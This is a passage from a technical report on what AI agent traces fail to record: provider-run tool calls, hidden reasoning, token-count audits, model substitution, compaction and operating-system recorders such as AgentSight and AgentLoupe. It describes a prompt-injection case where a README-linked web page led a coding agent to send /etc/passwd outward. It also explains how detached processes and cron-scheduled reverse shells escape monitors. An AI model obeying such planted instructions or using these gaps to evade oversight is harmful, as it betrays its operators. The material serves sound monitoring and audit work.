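| xAI: remote tool server | Yes | Yes | Always in the Responses API; on request in xAI's own library | Not stated | Oct 2026 |

xAI's documentation is inconsistent about results. *Tool Usage Details* states that the response does not include the outputs of provider-run tools, while *Streaming & Synchronous Requests* gives the settings for including them. xAI last updated both pages on 10 October 2026. The first probably describes the default, but a developer who needs the outputs for an audit should send a test request and look.

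Two harnesses that use the same xAI model and search tool can also end up with different records of what the search found if they use different interfaces. The web search setting in xAI's own library returns the tool's output, while the corresponding setting in the interface that follows OpenAI's format returns the sources.

### Full reports, partial reports and no report

OpenAI's reporting on remote tool servers is the most detailed in the table. In its example, which uses a server that rolls dice, the response contains the list of tools the server offers, the argument "2d4 + 1", the output "4" and an empty error field. A reviewer can compare the model's answer with what the tool returned. OpenAI can pass on what it sent to the server and what it received, but not what the server did in between.

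The list of tools can also go out of date during a long run, so that a tool's recorded description no longer matches what the tool does. OpenAI warns that a server may change the behaviour of its tools without notice, and OpenAI does not fetch the list again while an earlier copy remains in the conversation.

Anthropic's documented page fetch also returns the page's address and text. With a report like this, the reviewer in the purchasing example could have read the news page that was missing from the trace.

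Each result from Anthropic's web search contains the page's address, title, date of last update and encrypted content. The harness has to send the encrypted content back unchanged in later requests, where Anthropic decrypts it for the model. The company running the harness therefore has a copy of the content in its log but can't read it. A reviewer can visit the address, but the page may have changed since the run. If the answer cites the page, the response also includes a short readable excerpt.

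OpenAI's report on a web search depends partly on what the harness requests. By default, the harness gets only the addresses that the answer cites. The optional "sources" field returns every address the model consulted, often a longer list. If the model consulted twelve pages about a supplier and cited three, the default record omits nine, and one of those might have contradicted the answer. OpenAI also warns that a search entry "usually (but not always)" includes the queries, so an adapter should record a missing query as unknown.

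xAI's default record contains the calls and their arguments without the results, and a call in that record may have failed. The response has two separate tallies: a list of every attempted call, and a count of successful calls for each category of tool. Searching the web and opening a page belong to the same category. Suppose the list has five such attempts and the count is four. One call failed, but these two tallies don't identify it. It could be the fetch of a page that does not exist, in which case a reader who saw only the list would wrongly conclude that the model had read it.

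In versions of Anthropic's search tool from February 2026 onwards, the model can write code that runs the searches and filters the results, and it then reads only what the code outputs. By default the response still includes these nested searches, each with a "caller" field that identifies the code execution that ran it. The listed results are what the code received, and the model may not have read all of them.

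The harness can also leave these searches out of the response by setting "response_inclusion" to "excluded", which Anthropic offers for agents that don't need the raw search content. The response then omits the nested calls and their results once the code has finished, so the log contains a code execution but no search entries. A reviewer can explain the gap only if the harness logged its own request, including this setting. The usage figures in Anthropic's responses include a count of web searches, so a reviewer could notice the omission if that count includes the excluded searches.

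OpenAI's Chat Completions interface omits even more. Its search model always searches the web before it answers, but the response contains only the text and the cited URLs. A reader who knows this can infer that a search took place, but can't see the queries or the uncited pages. OpenAI provides the complete source list only through its other interface.

Developers can close many of these gaps by changing a setting or an interface, unlike the gaps left by hidden reasoning or model routing. But a missing result looks the same whatever the reason. In *BUG*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that code execution returned no outputs until they added the right setting to the request. Another user's report, *Responses API*, describes background requests that lost the outputs even with the setting in place. That report is unconfirmed, but it is a reason to check responses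 as well as requests.

### Events that the client loses

A trace can lack tool calls even when the provider returns all of them, because the harness has to recognise the returned blocks and store them. AG2, an open-source framework for building agents, had a fault of this kind. Pull request 2695 in its repository, *fix(beta): persist server-side builtin tool calls in history* (vvlrff, 2026), reports that AG2's client "silently dropped" the blocks the provider returned, so the calls were missing from the agent's history. The fault affected web search, page fetches, code execution and image generation, among others. AG2 merged the fix on 27 April 2026.

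If a company built its older traces from the history of an affected version, a trace without web searches is no evidence that the agent didn't search, because that version omitted the calls silently. The company can recover the missing calls only if it stored the raw responses.

Agno, another agent framework, fixed a related fault a month earlier. Agno's *Keep Claude on track across multi-turn conversations with server tool results* (2026) explains that the framework left provider-run tool blocks out of later requests to Claude, so the model lost track of what it had done earlier in the conversation. That fault had a symptom, but if a client keeps the blocks in the conversation and omits them only from the audit log, the agent works normally and nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

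Two months later, Agno had to correct the opposite mistake. Google's managed agents run their tools in a sandbox on Google's servers, but Agno had treated those steps as calls for the client to run. It looked for local functions with the same names, failed to find them, and sent Google invalid requests. Agno's *Stop server-side tool calls from breaking managed Gemini agents* (2026) announced that the framework would now skip these steps.

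The part of a harness that executes tools is right to skip provider-run calls, since the provider has already run them, but the part that keeps the log should still record them. xAI warns that its own library lists finished provider-run calls alongside client-run calls that are still waiting, and tells developers to check each call's type and execute only the client-run ones. A harness can follow that advice and still log every call if it writes the log before it filters the list.

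Developers can test for such losses by sending a request that requires a web search and comparing the raw response with the finished trace. If the response contains provider-run calls that are missing from the trace, the fault is in the client. The test is worth repeating after every upgrade.

### OpenTelemetry's server tool call

An adapter must also choose how to represent a provider-run call. An OpenTelemetry Python library for recording generative AI makes the call and its result parts of a message, next to the model's text. The purchasing agent's search might look like this, with invented values and a shortened result.

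```
type                       server_tool_call
id                         srvtoolu_01
name                       web_search
server_tool_call           {"query": "supplier 4471 news"}

type                       server_tool_call_response
id                         srvtoolu_01
server_tool_call_response  {"url": "...", "title": "...",
                            "encrypted_content": "..."}
```

The type shows that the provider ran the tool. The identifier is optional, but when the provider supplies one, it links the two parts. The last field of each part can hold whatever the provider returned, so the adapter doesn't have to convert Anthropic's and OpenAI's results to the same layout. Software reading the trace must therefore parse each provider's format to extract what the search returned.

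A call to a tool that the client runs can appear twice in a trace. In OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, the request for a weather tool appears as part of the model's message. If the developer has added recording code to the tool, its execution also appears as a separate tool span. The harness measures that span itself, so the span includes several details that the message parts lack.

| | Server tool call in a message | Tool span from the harness |
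|---|---|---|
| Start and end | No fields | The harness's own measurements |
| Success or failure | No common field; perhaps in the provider's payload | An error type if the call failed |
| Place in the trace | Inside the message of a model request | Its own entry, with a link to its parent |
| Basis | The provider's report | The harness's execution of the tool |
| With content capture off | Absent | Present, without arguments or result |

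The last row matters most in practice, because server tool calls count as message content and content capture is off by default. A trace of the purchasing agent could then show that a shell script ran and how long it took, but have no entry for the web searches. A company that keeps content capture off would need to extract at least the name and identifier of each provider-run call and store them elsewhere on the span.

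Timing is harder to recover. The model request's span covers everything the provider did before the response was complete, so if it lasted 40 seconds, the reader can't tell whether the search took two seconds or 35. A streaming harness can roughly estimate the search time by recording when each block arrives. Anthropic streams a direct call as the model writes it and delivers the result block in one piece, so the interval between them approximates the duration. Network delays and buffering affect this estimate, and a call that waits for a client-run tool, like the page fetch above, would need separate treatment.

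A developer could use those arrival times to create an ordinary tool span for the search, so that provider-run and client-run tools appear side by side in a viewer. The span should be labelled to show that the provider ran the tool and that the harness estimated the times. Without the label, a reader would assume that the harness had run the search and measured it directly. If the provider's report were wrong, for instance about which page it had fetched, the new span would repeat the error and appear to confirm it.

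## Hidden reasoning, model routing and other steps inside the provider

Providers can report in full the tool calls they run, although some do so only on request. They disclose much less about the rest of their work. A harness may get only a summary of the model's reasoning, and nothing about instructions the provider added or other models it called. Outsiders can test for some of these steps, but most tests show how a service behaves overall and can't establish what happened in a particular run.

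### What comes back of the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The purchasing agent's model might write that the supplier's address differs between the contract and the database, and attribute the difference to a typing error. A reviewer would want to read that step, because the email the model then writes might not mention the difference.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the response to the harness contains a thinking block with a text field and a signature. The text is a summary written by a different model from the one the harness called. The signature is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the harness sends back unchanged so that Anthropic can decrypt it for the model in later requests. No setting returns the full reasoning unencrypted. On the Claude 5 models and several earlier ones, the summary is also off by default,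 so the text field is empty.

According to Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return a summary instead. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that reasoning tokens are not visible through its interface, although they take up space in the model's context window and customers pay for them as output. OpenAI also offers summaries, and encrypted reasoning for harnesses that store the conversation themselves.

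An empty thinking block shows that the model reasoned and Anthropic withheld the text. If there is no block, the model may have skipped reasoning because the request was simple, or the harness may have changed the thinking setting between a tool call and its result, in which case Anthropic silently disables thinking for that request. An adapter that discards empty blocks makes these cases look the same. Adapters should keep the block, its signature and the settings in the request.

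If the summary of the purchasing agent's reasoning doesn't mention the address, a reviewer can't tell whether the model overlooked the mismatch or noticed it and the summarising model left it out. The instructions to the summarising model may also change, as AWS's *Extended thinking* warns, so summaries from different months may differ in detail even if the reasoning was similar.

Asking the model to write its reasoning into the answer is not a reliable way to recover the hidden reasoning. On several current Claude models, Anthropic may refuse such a request and give "reasoning_extraction" as the category. Any answer would be newly generated text, which might not match the hidden reasoning.

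#### How much of the output is hidden

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the ratio of reasoning tokens to answer tokens for four OpenAI models. The last two columns below apply each ratio to a 500-token answer.

| Model | Reasoning tokens per answer token | Unseen tokens | Share of billed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 38.71 | 19,355 | 97.5% |
| o3 | 25.35 | 12,675 | 96.2% |
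| o3-mini | 46.33 | 23,165 | 97.9% |
| o4-mini | 25.03 | 12,515 | 96.2% |

For o3, 500 visible tokens come with 500 × 25.35 = 12,675 unseen tokens. The customer pays for 13,175 output tokens and can read 500 of them.

These models are now old, and the ratio depends heavily on the task. A maths problem can need pages of reasoning for a one-line answer, while a long report may need little reasoning per sentence. The newer figures discussed below, from July 2026, come from two forum users who asked GPT-5.6 for chess moves. One four-character reply took 21,064 reasoning tokens, but that is little help in estimating the ratio for an agent that writes emails.

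Individual requests also vary around an average. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) prints the usage data from one call to o4-mini, including these figures.

```
prompt_tokens         130
completion_tokens    2950
  reasoning_tokens   2624
total_tokens         3080
```

Subtracting the reasoning tokens from the completion tokens leaves 326 for the answer. The ratio of reasoning tokens to answer tokens is about 8, a third of the average in the table, but 89 per cent of the output is still hidden.

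### Checking a reported token count

For many requests, the token count is the only measure of how much hidden reasoning took place. The provider produces this count and earns more when it is higher.

The cheapest check is arithmetic. In the o4-mini call, the reasoning tokens and the visible answer add up to the completion tokens. In *Gpt-5.6*, a July 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported calls in which they did not. The reply of four characters had a reported output of 466,818 tokens, about 22 times its 21,064 reasoning tokens. In another call, the model used 3,624 reasoning tokens in seven pieces and gave a four-character answer, but the reported output was 18,124. The users suspected that OpenAI's counter added the running total of reasoning tokens again after every piece. For seven equal pieces, that would add four times the reasoning count:

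3,624 + (4 × 3,624) + 4 = 18,124

The match is exact, and one user found that the bill was based on the larger number. The explanation is still a claim by customers. OpenAI's support staff asked for the request identifiers and escalated the case, but that doesn't confirm it. The users noticed the problem only because two fields in the same response contradicted each other. If the reasoning count had been wrong by the same amount, the sums would have agreed.

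#### A hash tree and a relevance test

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) presents a way to check the count of hidden reasoning tokens without revealing the reasoning. The method needs a trusted auditor and the provider's cooperation.

The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. An embedding model chosen by the auditor turns each token and each block into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The provider joins each token's numbers to those of its block to form the token's fingerprint. It then hashes each fingerprint into a short code that changes if the fingerprint changes at all, and builds a tree by combining the hashes in pairs until one remains. With four tokens, the tree looks like this:

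```
            root = H(h12, h34)
           /                  \
   h12 = H(h1, h2)      h34 = H(h3, h4)
     /        \            /        \
    h1        h2          h3        h4
```

The provider gives the auditor the root, which commits the provider to all the fingerprints. To check token 3, the auditor asks for the token's fingerprint, h4 and h12. It then computes h3, h34 and the root, and compares this root with the one it already holds. A provider that changed the token afterwards would fail this check. For the 12,675 tokens in the o3 example, the tree has 16,384 leaves after padding, and each check needs only 14 neighbouring hashes.

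The tree doesn't prove that the tokens are genuine, because a provider could fill it with nonsense before computing the root. CoIn therefore also tests relevance, using two small neural networks to estimate whether sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the final answer. The auditor starts with about 30 per cent of the blocks and samples more if they fail. If no sample passes, the auditor flags the response, and the user can ask the provider to disclose the reasoning.

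Sun and colleagues tested CoIn by adding false tokens to reasoning from the open model DeepSeek-R1. When false tokens outnumbered genuine ones by three to one, CoIn detected up to 94.7 per cent of the inflated responses. When the provider forged 10 per cent of the tokens, detection fell to 40.1 per cent. CoIn's networks also misclassified some honest reasoning. The network that compares blocks with answers recognised 87.9 per cent of honest samples, and the one that compares tokens with blocks recognised 82.9 per cent. Each network was measured separately, and the full procedure can correct some errors by sampling further blocks.

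This is difficult partly because genuine reasoning includes false starts. Sun and colleagues gave a language model, which could read the text, the blocks that the relevance test had misclassified. The model also misclassified 36.7 per cent of the genuine blocks in that set. An auditor who treats irrelevance as a sign of fraud will therefore accuse some honest providers.

#### Predicting the length of the reasoning

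PALACE, a system by Wang and colleagues, uses a small language model to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer, so it doesn't need embeddings of the hidden text. A separate classifier first sorts the prompt into a subject area, and PALACE then loads a version of the model trained for that area. An auditor compares the prediction with the provider's count.

The training and test data came from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it, whose reasoning is public. The table gives the results for a version with 1.5 billion parameters.

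| Subject | Predictions within 33% of the true count | Average error | Error in the total over all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 88.4% | 18.4% | 4.8% |
| Maths | 63.8% | 36.5% | 6.7% |
| Programming | 58.4% | 48.5% | 7.8% |
| Medicine | 59.7% | 33.6% | 16.7% |

For a true count of 12,675, any prediction from about 8,500 to 16,900 counts as correct, yet more than a third of the predictions for maths miss even a range this wide. PALACE is therefore a poor check on one run. It works better for a monthly bill, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but the error in the total could still be larger than a consistent overcharge of 5 per cent.

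A provider would also have to release examples of its model's reasoning before anyone could train such a predictor for a closed model, so both the count and the standard for judging it would come from the provider.

#### When the provider is dishonest

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested CoIn, PALACE and a third method against a simulated provider that knew how the audits worked. The third method, which applies when the customer can read the reasoning, compares reported counts with estimates from the text and adds up the evidence over many requests.

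| Method | Evidence under the provider's control | Average inflation without detection |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | The reasoning submitted for audit | Up to 1,469% |
| PALACE | The answer and the training examples | Up to 247% |
| Estimates from visible reasoning | The reported counts | 50.85% |

Inflating a fair charge of $100 by 1,469 per cent would bring it to $1,569. In the CoIn case, the auditor could confirm that the provider had committed to some relevant text, but not that the model had generated it while answering the request. Making the reasoning visible didn't remove the problem either, because the same text can be split into different sequences of tokens, with different counts.

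Better tests can make cheating harder. In one experiment by Hoque and colleagues, choosing CoIn's scoring network only after the provider had committed to its reasoning cut the share of fabricated blocks that passed from 73 per cent to 28 per cent or less. They argue that closing the gap requires evidence the provider doesn't control, such as a third party repeating the computation. Their study covers three methods and doesn't show that any real provider inflates its counts, or that a sound audit is impossible. In a trace, "reasoning_tokens: 12675" is the count the provider reported, and the trace should identify that source next to the number.

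### Which model answered

The model that answers a request may not be the one requested. A service may fall back on a second model when the first is overloaded, and a router may choose a model or supplier for each request. A dishonest service may also substitute a cheaper model and charge for the expensive one.

If the service reports the change, a trace can record it in separate fields for the requested and responding models. OpenAI's response to the o4-mini call above gives the dated name "o4-mini-2025-04-16". A dated name narrows down the version but doesn't show how the provider ran the model.

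Two honest suppliers can run the same model differently. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, examined two models with public weights that many companies offer through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to suppliers. The study treated ten of the endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests, separately because their suppliers stored the model's weights at very low precision, documented that they added their own instructions, or ignored the requested temperature, which controls how random the output is. A test for model substitution therefore has to distinguish a different model from an unusual configuration of the same one.

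#### Testing against the model's weights

*API-TAIL* runs a local copy of the advertised model and uses it to judge each response the endpoint returned. For every token, it computes the surprisal s, which is high if the model gave that token a low probability. It also computes the surprisal H that the model would produce on average at that point, and the variance σ² around it. The score of a whole response is

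z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

A response typical of the advertised model scores near zero. Another model may produce tokens that the advertised model would rarely produce, which raises the score.

Legitimate differences in configuration tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor searches for the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. The auditor then counts the responses that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from running the genuine model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

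On 26 ordinary endpoints presumed honest, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9 per cent of audits. Its developers then simulated cheating by mixing real responses from other models into the sample. When about 10 per cent of 200 requests went to another model, the test caught at least 69 per cent of cases in 13 of 16 set-ups. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges. Two earlier methods, including a rank-based test from 2025, caught none of the main cases with short responses when they had to allow for the same range of honest configurations.

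The test did worst when the substitute was closely related to the advertised model. When a tenth of the responses came from Qwen3.6-27B instead of its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, under ordinary user settings, the test caught 69 per cent of cases if a third party served the older model, but none if the developer's own platform did, even with 400 requests. Failure to detect a substitution is therefore much stronger evidence against some substitutes than others.

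#### Testing against a trusted endpoint

Only the developer can run API-TAIL on a model whose weights are secret. Other tests compare the suspect service with a trusted endpoint for the same model, normally the developer's own. These tests are meant for checking relays, which are companies that resell access to models.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) sends the same probe questions to both services, tests whether the answers have the same distribution, and combines the results into one statistic. With access to the likely substitute models, it can also identify which one was used and estimate the share of requests that went to it. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limit of what the model knows, where a cheaper model should give different answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses prompts that ask for random output and runs a small pilot to estimate how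 many requests the full audit will need.

Some evidence supports the concern about relays. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that linked 17 unofficial interfaces to 187 academic papers and found deceptive claims about models. It also cites audits of commercial gateways that found silent substitution and billing errors of up to 62.8 per cent.

These comparisons don't help a company that doubts the answers it gets from the developer's own interface, because it has no more trustworthy source to compare them with. The company can ask the same questions every week and notice when the answers change, but it can't tell from this whether the model changed or only its configuration.

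#### From a service to a single run

All these tests use a sample of requests. Suppose an auditor establishes that a relay sends 10 per cent of requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper model. The purchasing agent made four model requests, so the chance that the advertised model answered all of them is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. The auditor can't tell from the result which of the four, if any, went to the cheaper model. An audit in November also can't establish which model answered in June.

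Agents' long conversations create a further difficulty. If a relay switches models halfway through, the second model continues text that the first one wrote, and its output may partly resemble the first model's. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tests for this by giving the official model the same history and comparing the continuations. The test detected 81 per cent of switches between closed models and 90 to 100 per cent of switches between locally run models. It needs many calls to the official model. It also needs the conversation exactly as the relay received it, so it would be impossible if the harness overwrote old messages.

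### Added instructions and internal model calls

Even if the right model answers, it may have received a different prompt from the one in the harness's log, because the provider can add instructions before passing the prompt to the model.

Chen and colleagues studied additions that make answers longer, since a provider that charges by the token earns more from long answers. Unlike the hidden reasoning discussed above, these extra tokens are visible and correctly counted, but the customer doesn't know how long the answer would otherwise have been. On four open models, each of the five manipulations made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by an average of 1.88 percentage points.

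The check sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request that encourages a longer answer. The request makes a normal service write much more, but it adds far less text if the service already lengthens its answers, because the model is already putting off the end of its response. The check reached an average detection score of 85.1 per cent on the four models, with false alarms below 2 per cent.

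Chen and colleagues then tried the check on 15 commercial services and flagged seven. Those seven behaved as if something was lengthening their answers, but this is weaker evidence than the results on open models, where the researchers controlled the manipulation and knew the right answer. The check is also specific to length, so detecting an added instruction to prefer one supplier over another would need a different test.

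A provider can also call other models while it handles a request. Anthropic, for example, documents a call to the model that summarises the reasoning. Sun and colleagues describe services in which several agents plan, divide up and check a task on the provider's side, exchanging messages that the customer pays for but never receives. The provider could make unnecessary calls or report calls that it never made.

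Usage fields give limited evidence of this work. Before sending a request, the harness can use an OpenAI function to count its input tokens. If the response then reports a much higher input count, the provider has added text or processed the conversation more than once. The reported total doesn't show which of these happened, and both counts come from the provider. If the response doesn't report usage for internal calls, a longer wait may be the only sign of them.

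Sun and colleagues add that a provider could replace a live tool with a cheaper one, for example by answering from stored pages while reporting a web search. An auditor can test for this by publishing a page with a random code and asking the agent for the code at that address. A correct answer shows that somebody fetched the page for that request, but the next search may work differently.

### Context compaction

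Compaction replaces a long conversation with a shorter version. A harness that compacts the conversation itself, as Codex does, can log the replacement. A provider can also shorten the conversation on its own servers, in which case the harness's log still contains messages that the model no longer receives.

Providers remove some reasoning routinely. In a conversation of several turns, OpenAI discards the reasoning from earlier turns, according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Anthropic may strip thinking blocks that would make the structure of a conversation invalid. Both providers document these removals, but the response won't necessarily show each one.

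A drop in the input token count is the best sign of a larger cut. If request 30 has 150,000 input tokens, the harness adds 900 tokens of new messages, and request 31 has only 40,000, something has shortened the conversation. The comparison has to include cached tokens, which some providers count separately. A fall in cached tokens alone doesn't show a cut, because cached copies also expire.

The count doesn't show what the provider removed. If the purchasing agent's user had written "don't contact the supplier directly" near the beginning, the summary may or may not have kept that instruction. An agent that then contacted the supplier may have ignored the instruction or no longer had it, and the harness's log would be the same in both cases. The harness could ask the model to repeat the instruction, but this would test what the conversation contained at the time of the question, not when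 the agent made the mistake.

### Safety filters

Providers check requests and responses for dangerous content, and a filter may block an answer or alter what the harness receives. Refusals usually leave the clearest evidence of this filtering. For example, the "reasoning_extraction" category in Anthropic's responses identifies one reason for a refusal. An adapter should preserve that category, since a refusal and a failed request suggest different explanations for what the agent did next.

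Filters can leave traces in reasoning too. Anthropic's *extended thinking*, in a version from August 2025, explains that when a safety system flagged part of the model's reasoning, Anthropic encrypted that part and returned it as a "redacted_thinking" block. A reader could tell that a filter had acted, but not what it had flagged. With the Claude 4 models, Anthropic began to encrypt all the reasoning in the signature field, as AWS describes, so encryption alone no longer indicates that a filter acted.

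A check that lets a request through may leave no sign. If a trace contains no refusal or redacted block, a filter may have found nothing or missed something, or there may have been no filter. A developer can roughly estimate the filter's current limits by sending harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones and seeing which the provider refuses, but the provider can change those limits without notice.

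### Retries and queueing

A request may wait behind other customers' requests before the model starts processing it. If a server fails, the provider may retry the request on another server and return only the successful response. Both delay the response, and that delay may be the only sign of them in the trace.

*The Trace That Stops at the Provider Boundary*, an engineer's blog post, divides a model call into network time, queueing, input processing and output generation. It compares two calls that both take three seconds.

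| | Call with a long output | Call with a long queue |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Queue | 0.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Processing of input | 0.6 s | 0.1 s |
| Generation of output | 2.1 s | 0.4 s |
| Total | 3.0 s | 3.0 s |
| First token after | 0.9 s | 2.6 s |

If a span records only a start and an end, a call whose first token came late looks the same as an equally long call whose first token came early. A harness that streams the response can tell them apart by recording when the first token arrives. That time doesn't show how much of the wait was spent in the queue and how much on processing the input. To separate those, the harness also needs the number of cached tokens, because a provider takes longer to process a long prompt that it can't read from its cache.

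Hidden reasoning complicates the measurement because it also happens before the first visible word. In the purchasing example, a 30-second wait could be due to a busy server, a failed first attempt or lengthy reasoning. The reported number of reasoning tokens helps distinguish these causes. If the model streams visible text at about 100 tokens per second, 3,000 reasoning tokens would account for the whole wait.

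The same calculation gives a rough check on the reasoning token count. At that speed, 12,675 reasoning tokens would take about two minutes, so a response that arrived complete after ten seconds would need an explanation. The explanation may be innocent, for instance that the provider generated several lines of reasoning in parallel. A long wait would not confirm the count either, because a queue can cause the same delay.

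Developers can learn more about queues by sending a short, fixed prompt at regular intervals. If responses to it slow down at the same time as the agent, the provider or the network is the likely cause. The blog post also recommends saving the request identifier that the provider returns with each response. The provider's staff need it to find the call in their logs, which may be the only place where a retry appears. OpenAI sells faster processing as a separate service tier. The harness should log the tier, or someone reading the trace could mistake a slower tier for a fault.

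### Why providers conceal these steps

Sun and colleagues give three reasons why providers hide their internal steps. Raw reasoning is long and messy, with abandoned attempts and occasional made-up details, and could confuse readers. It also exposes methods that a competitor could copy or an attacker could exploit. Finally, a provider that keeps its internal workings private can replace models, prompts and tools without breaking its customers' software.

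The providers mostly cite safety. OpenAI says it exposes reasoning only in summarised form "for safety", and Anthropic says summaries prevent misuse. Hoque and colleagues add that intermediate steps could leak private information about users.

Sun and colleagues counter that customers pay for operations they cannot observe, verify or dispute, while the provider profits both from a higher number of operations and from saving money on their quality. The problem goes beyond billing, because a company that acts on the purchasing agent's email relies on the reasoning behind it, whether or not the company can check the bill.

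Providers have much stronger reasons to keep some details secret than others. A competitor could train a model on thousands of pages of reasoning, but would learn little from the fact that a request waited two seconds or that a second model answered it. A provider could report these facts and still protect its methods. Providers also want to change internal parts freely, which is harder to reconcile with an audit, because a reviewer needs to know about unannounced changes when two similar runs end differently. If the provider reported a version number for the whole configuration, the reviewer could see that something had changed without learning what it was.

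Sun and colleagues assume that providers will keep hiding their operations, so they don't ask for full disclosure either. They propose that providers commit to encrypted or hashed records that an auditor can check later. This would prevent a provider from rewriting its account after a dispute began, but, as the tests of CoIn showed, it would not establish that the original account was true.

### What full reasoning would still leave out

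Even if a provider returned every word of the reasoning, the reviewer would have only the text that the model wrote before its answer. The model produces each word of that text through a large number of numerical operations, which the text doesn't describe. The text can omit reasons that affected the model's decision, or include a reason that played no part.

Some Claude models let the harness force a tool call, and Anthropic states that the response then starts with the call and has no thinking block. The model still has to choose the arguments. If the purchasing agent made a forced call to the order database with the wrong supplier number, the trace would contain the number and the result, but there would be no reasoning text, hidden or visible, to explain the choice.

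## Recording outside the agent program: operating system, network and tool servers

A customer can record far more activity on its own machines than its harness does, though it cannot install a recorder on the provider's servers. The two network requests missing from the purchasing example's trace came from a script on the company's own computer, so a recorder in the operating system could have logged both.

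### What a shell command can start

When a harness runs a shell command, the process it starts can start other programs, which can start more, and each of them can open files and network connections. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) write in *AgentSight* that "a single shell command escapes" the view of tools that record from inside the agent's framework.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. A temporary script can do its work and finish within milliseconds, before monitoring software next checks what is running. A command can also start a background process, detach it from the session and exit at once. The harness then logs a command that succeeded in a fraction of a second, while the background process may run for hours. Neither requires an attack, and developers often start a local web server in the second way.

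All these programs have to make a system call, a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system), to start another program, open a file or open a network connection. A recorder attached to system calls can log these actions even if the program has no code for producing spans. On Linux, developers usually build such recorders with eBPF, a mechanism that loads small programs into the kernel and runs them whenever a chosen event occurs. The kernel checks each program first and rejects it if, for example, it might never finish.

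A recorder on the company's network, for instance in a firewall, can also log the address, time and size of every connection that leaves the machine. But most connections are encrypted, and it is hard to tell from outside the machine which process opened a connection.

### How AgentSight links model traffic to system calls

A kernel log shows that a process opened a connection, but not what the agent was trying to do. AgentSight, an open-source recorder, therefore combines kernel events with the agent's model traffic.

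1. AgentSight attaches probes to SSL_read and SSL_write, two functions in the library that encrypts network traffic. The probes copy requests before encryption and responses after decryption, so the harness needs no changes.
2. Other probes, in the kernel, record when a process starts a program, opens a file or opens a connection.
3. A filter in the kernel follows every process that the agent starts, and every process that those start in turn. It discards events from all other processes, which would otherwise fill the log.
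4. AgentSight links the model's responses to the system calls by process ancestry, timing and matching arguments. It looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response, and for file names, addresses or commands that appear in both.
5. A second language model reads the combined trace and writes an assessment of it, with a confidence score.

Suppose the purchasing agent's model requests the command "./check_supplier.sh 4471", and 200 milliseconds later a descendant of the harness starts a program with that name and argument. The timing, process ancestry and command text all link the program to the request. The script's connection to the credit-rating service is harder to link. The service's address doesn't appear in the model's response and the connection may open several seconds later, so only process ancestry ties it to the command.

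Zheng and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that the three clues together "definitively establish causal relationships". Ancestry is good evidence of which process started another, but timing and matching text are heuristics. For example, if a user takes a minute to approve a command, the command starts long after the time window has closed.

The copied traffic can also be used to check the harness. AG2's client dropped the blocks that reported provider-run tools, but a copy taken at the encryption library would still have contained them. However, the probes remove only the connection's encryption, so reasoning that the provider encrypted separately remains unreadable. The copy also lacks any step that the provider left out of its response.

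#### A small evaluation

Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead on one server with Claude Code. They ran each of three tasks three times with AgentSight and three times without it.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

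The claim of "less than 3%" overhead is based on the mean of 2.9 per cent. The 0.3 seconds that AgentSight added to the compilation could be due to chance, because there were three runs per task and no reported spread.

The evidence on detection is three case studies. In one, Zheng and colleagues told a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's README file sent the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction, reading /etc/passwd, which lists the machine's user accounts, and sending the contents to an outside server as a supposed build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, from the web page fetch to the outgoing transfer. The second model gave a high-confidence attack score and flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal.

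The other two cases concerned an agent that kept repeating a faulty web search, and six coding agents that delayed one another by locking files. Each case shows that AgentSight can record such a problem. Zheng and colleagues report no test on a larger set of attacks and harmless runs, so it is unknown how often the second model would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

### Actions that continue after the agent has stopped

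AgentSight's filter misses some activity that an agent schedules for later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who gets an agent to write a script and set it to run later with cron, a standard Linux scheduler. An hour later, cron runs the script, which opens a connection to the attacker and gives them a command line on the machine. By then the agent may have exited. AgentSight would discard these events because cron is not a descendant of the agent. The delay is also thousands of times longer than AgentSight's time window.

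AgentLoupe also reads traffic at the encryption library, but it labels processes, files and connections during the run instead of working out the links afterwards. When the probe detects a new prompt, AgentLoupe gives it a number and labels the process that sent it. Child processes inherit the label. If a labelled process writes to a file, the file gets the label too, and so does any process that later opens or executes the file. In the cron attack, the label would travel like this (the number is invented).

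```
holder of label 12    how it got the label
harness               sent the prompt
payload.sh            the harness wrote this file
shell                 cron started it, and it ran payload.sh
network connection    the shell opened it
```

The connection has the same label as the prompt, although an hour has passed and the agent's processes are gone.

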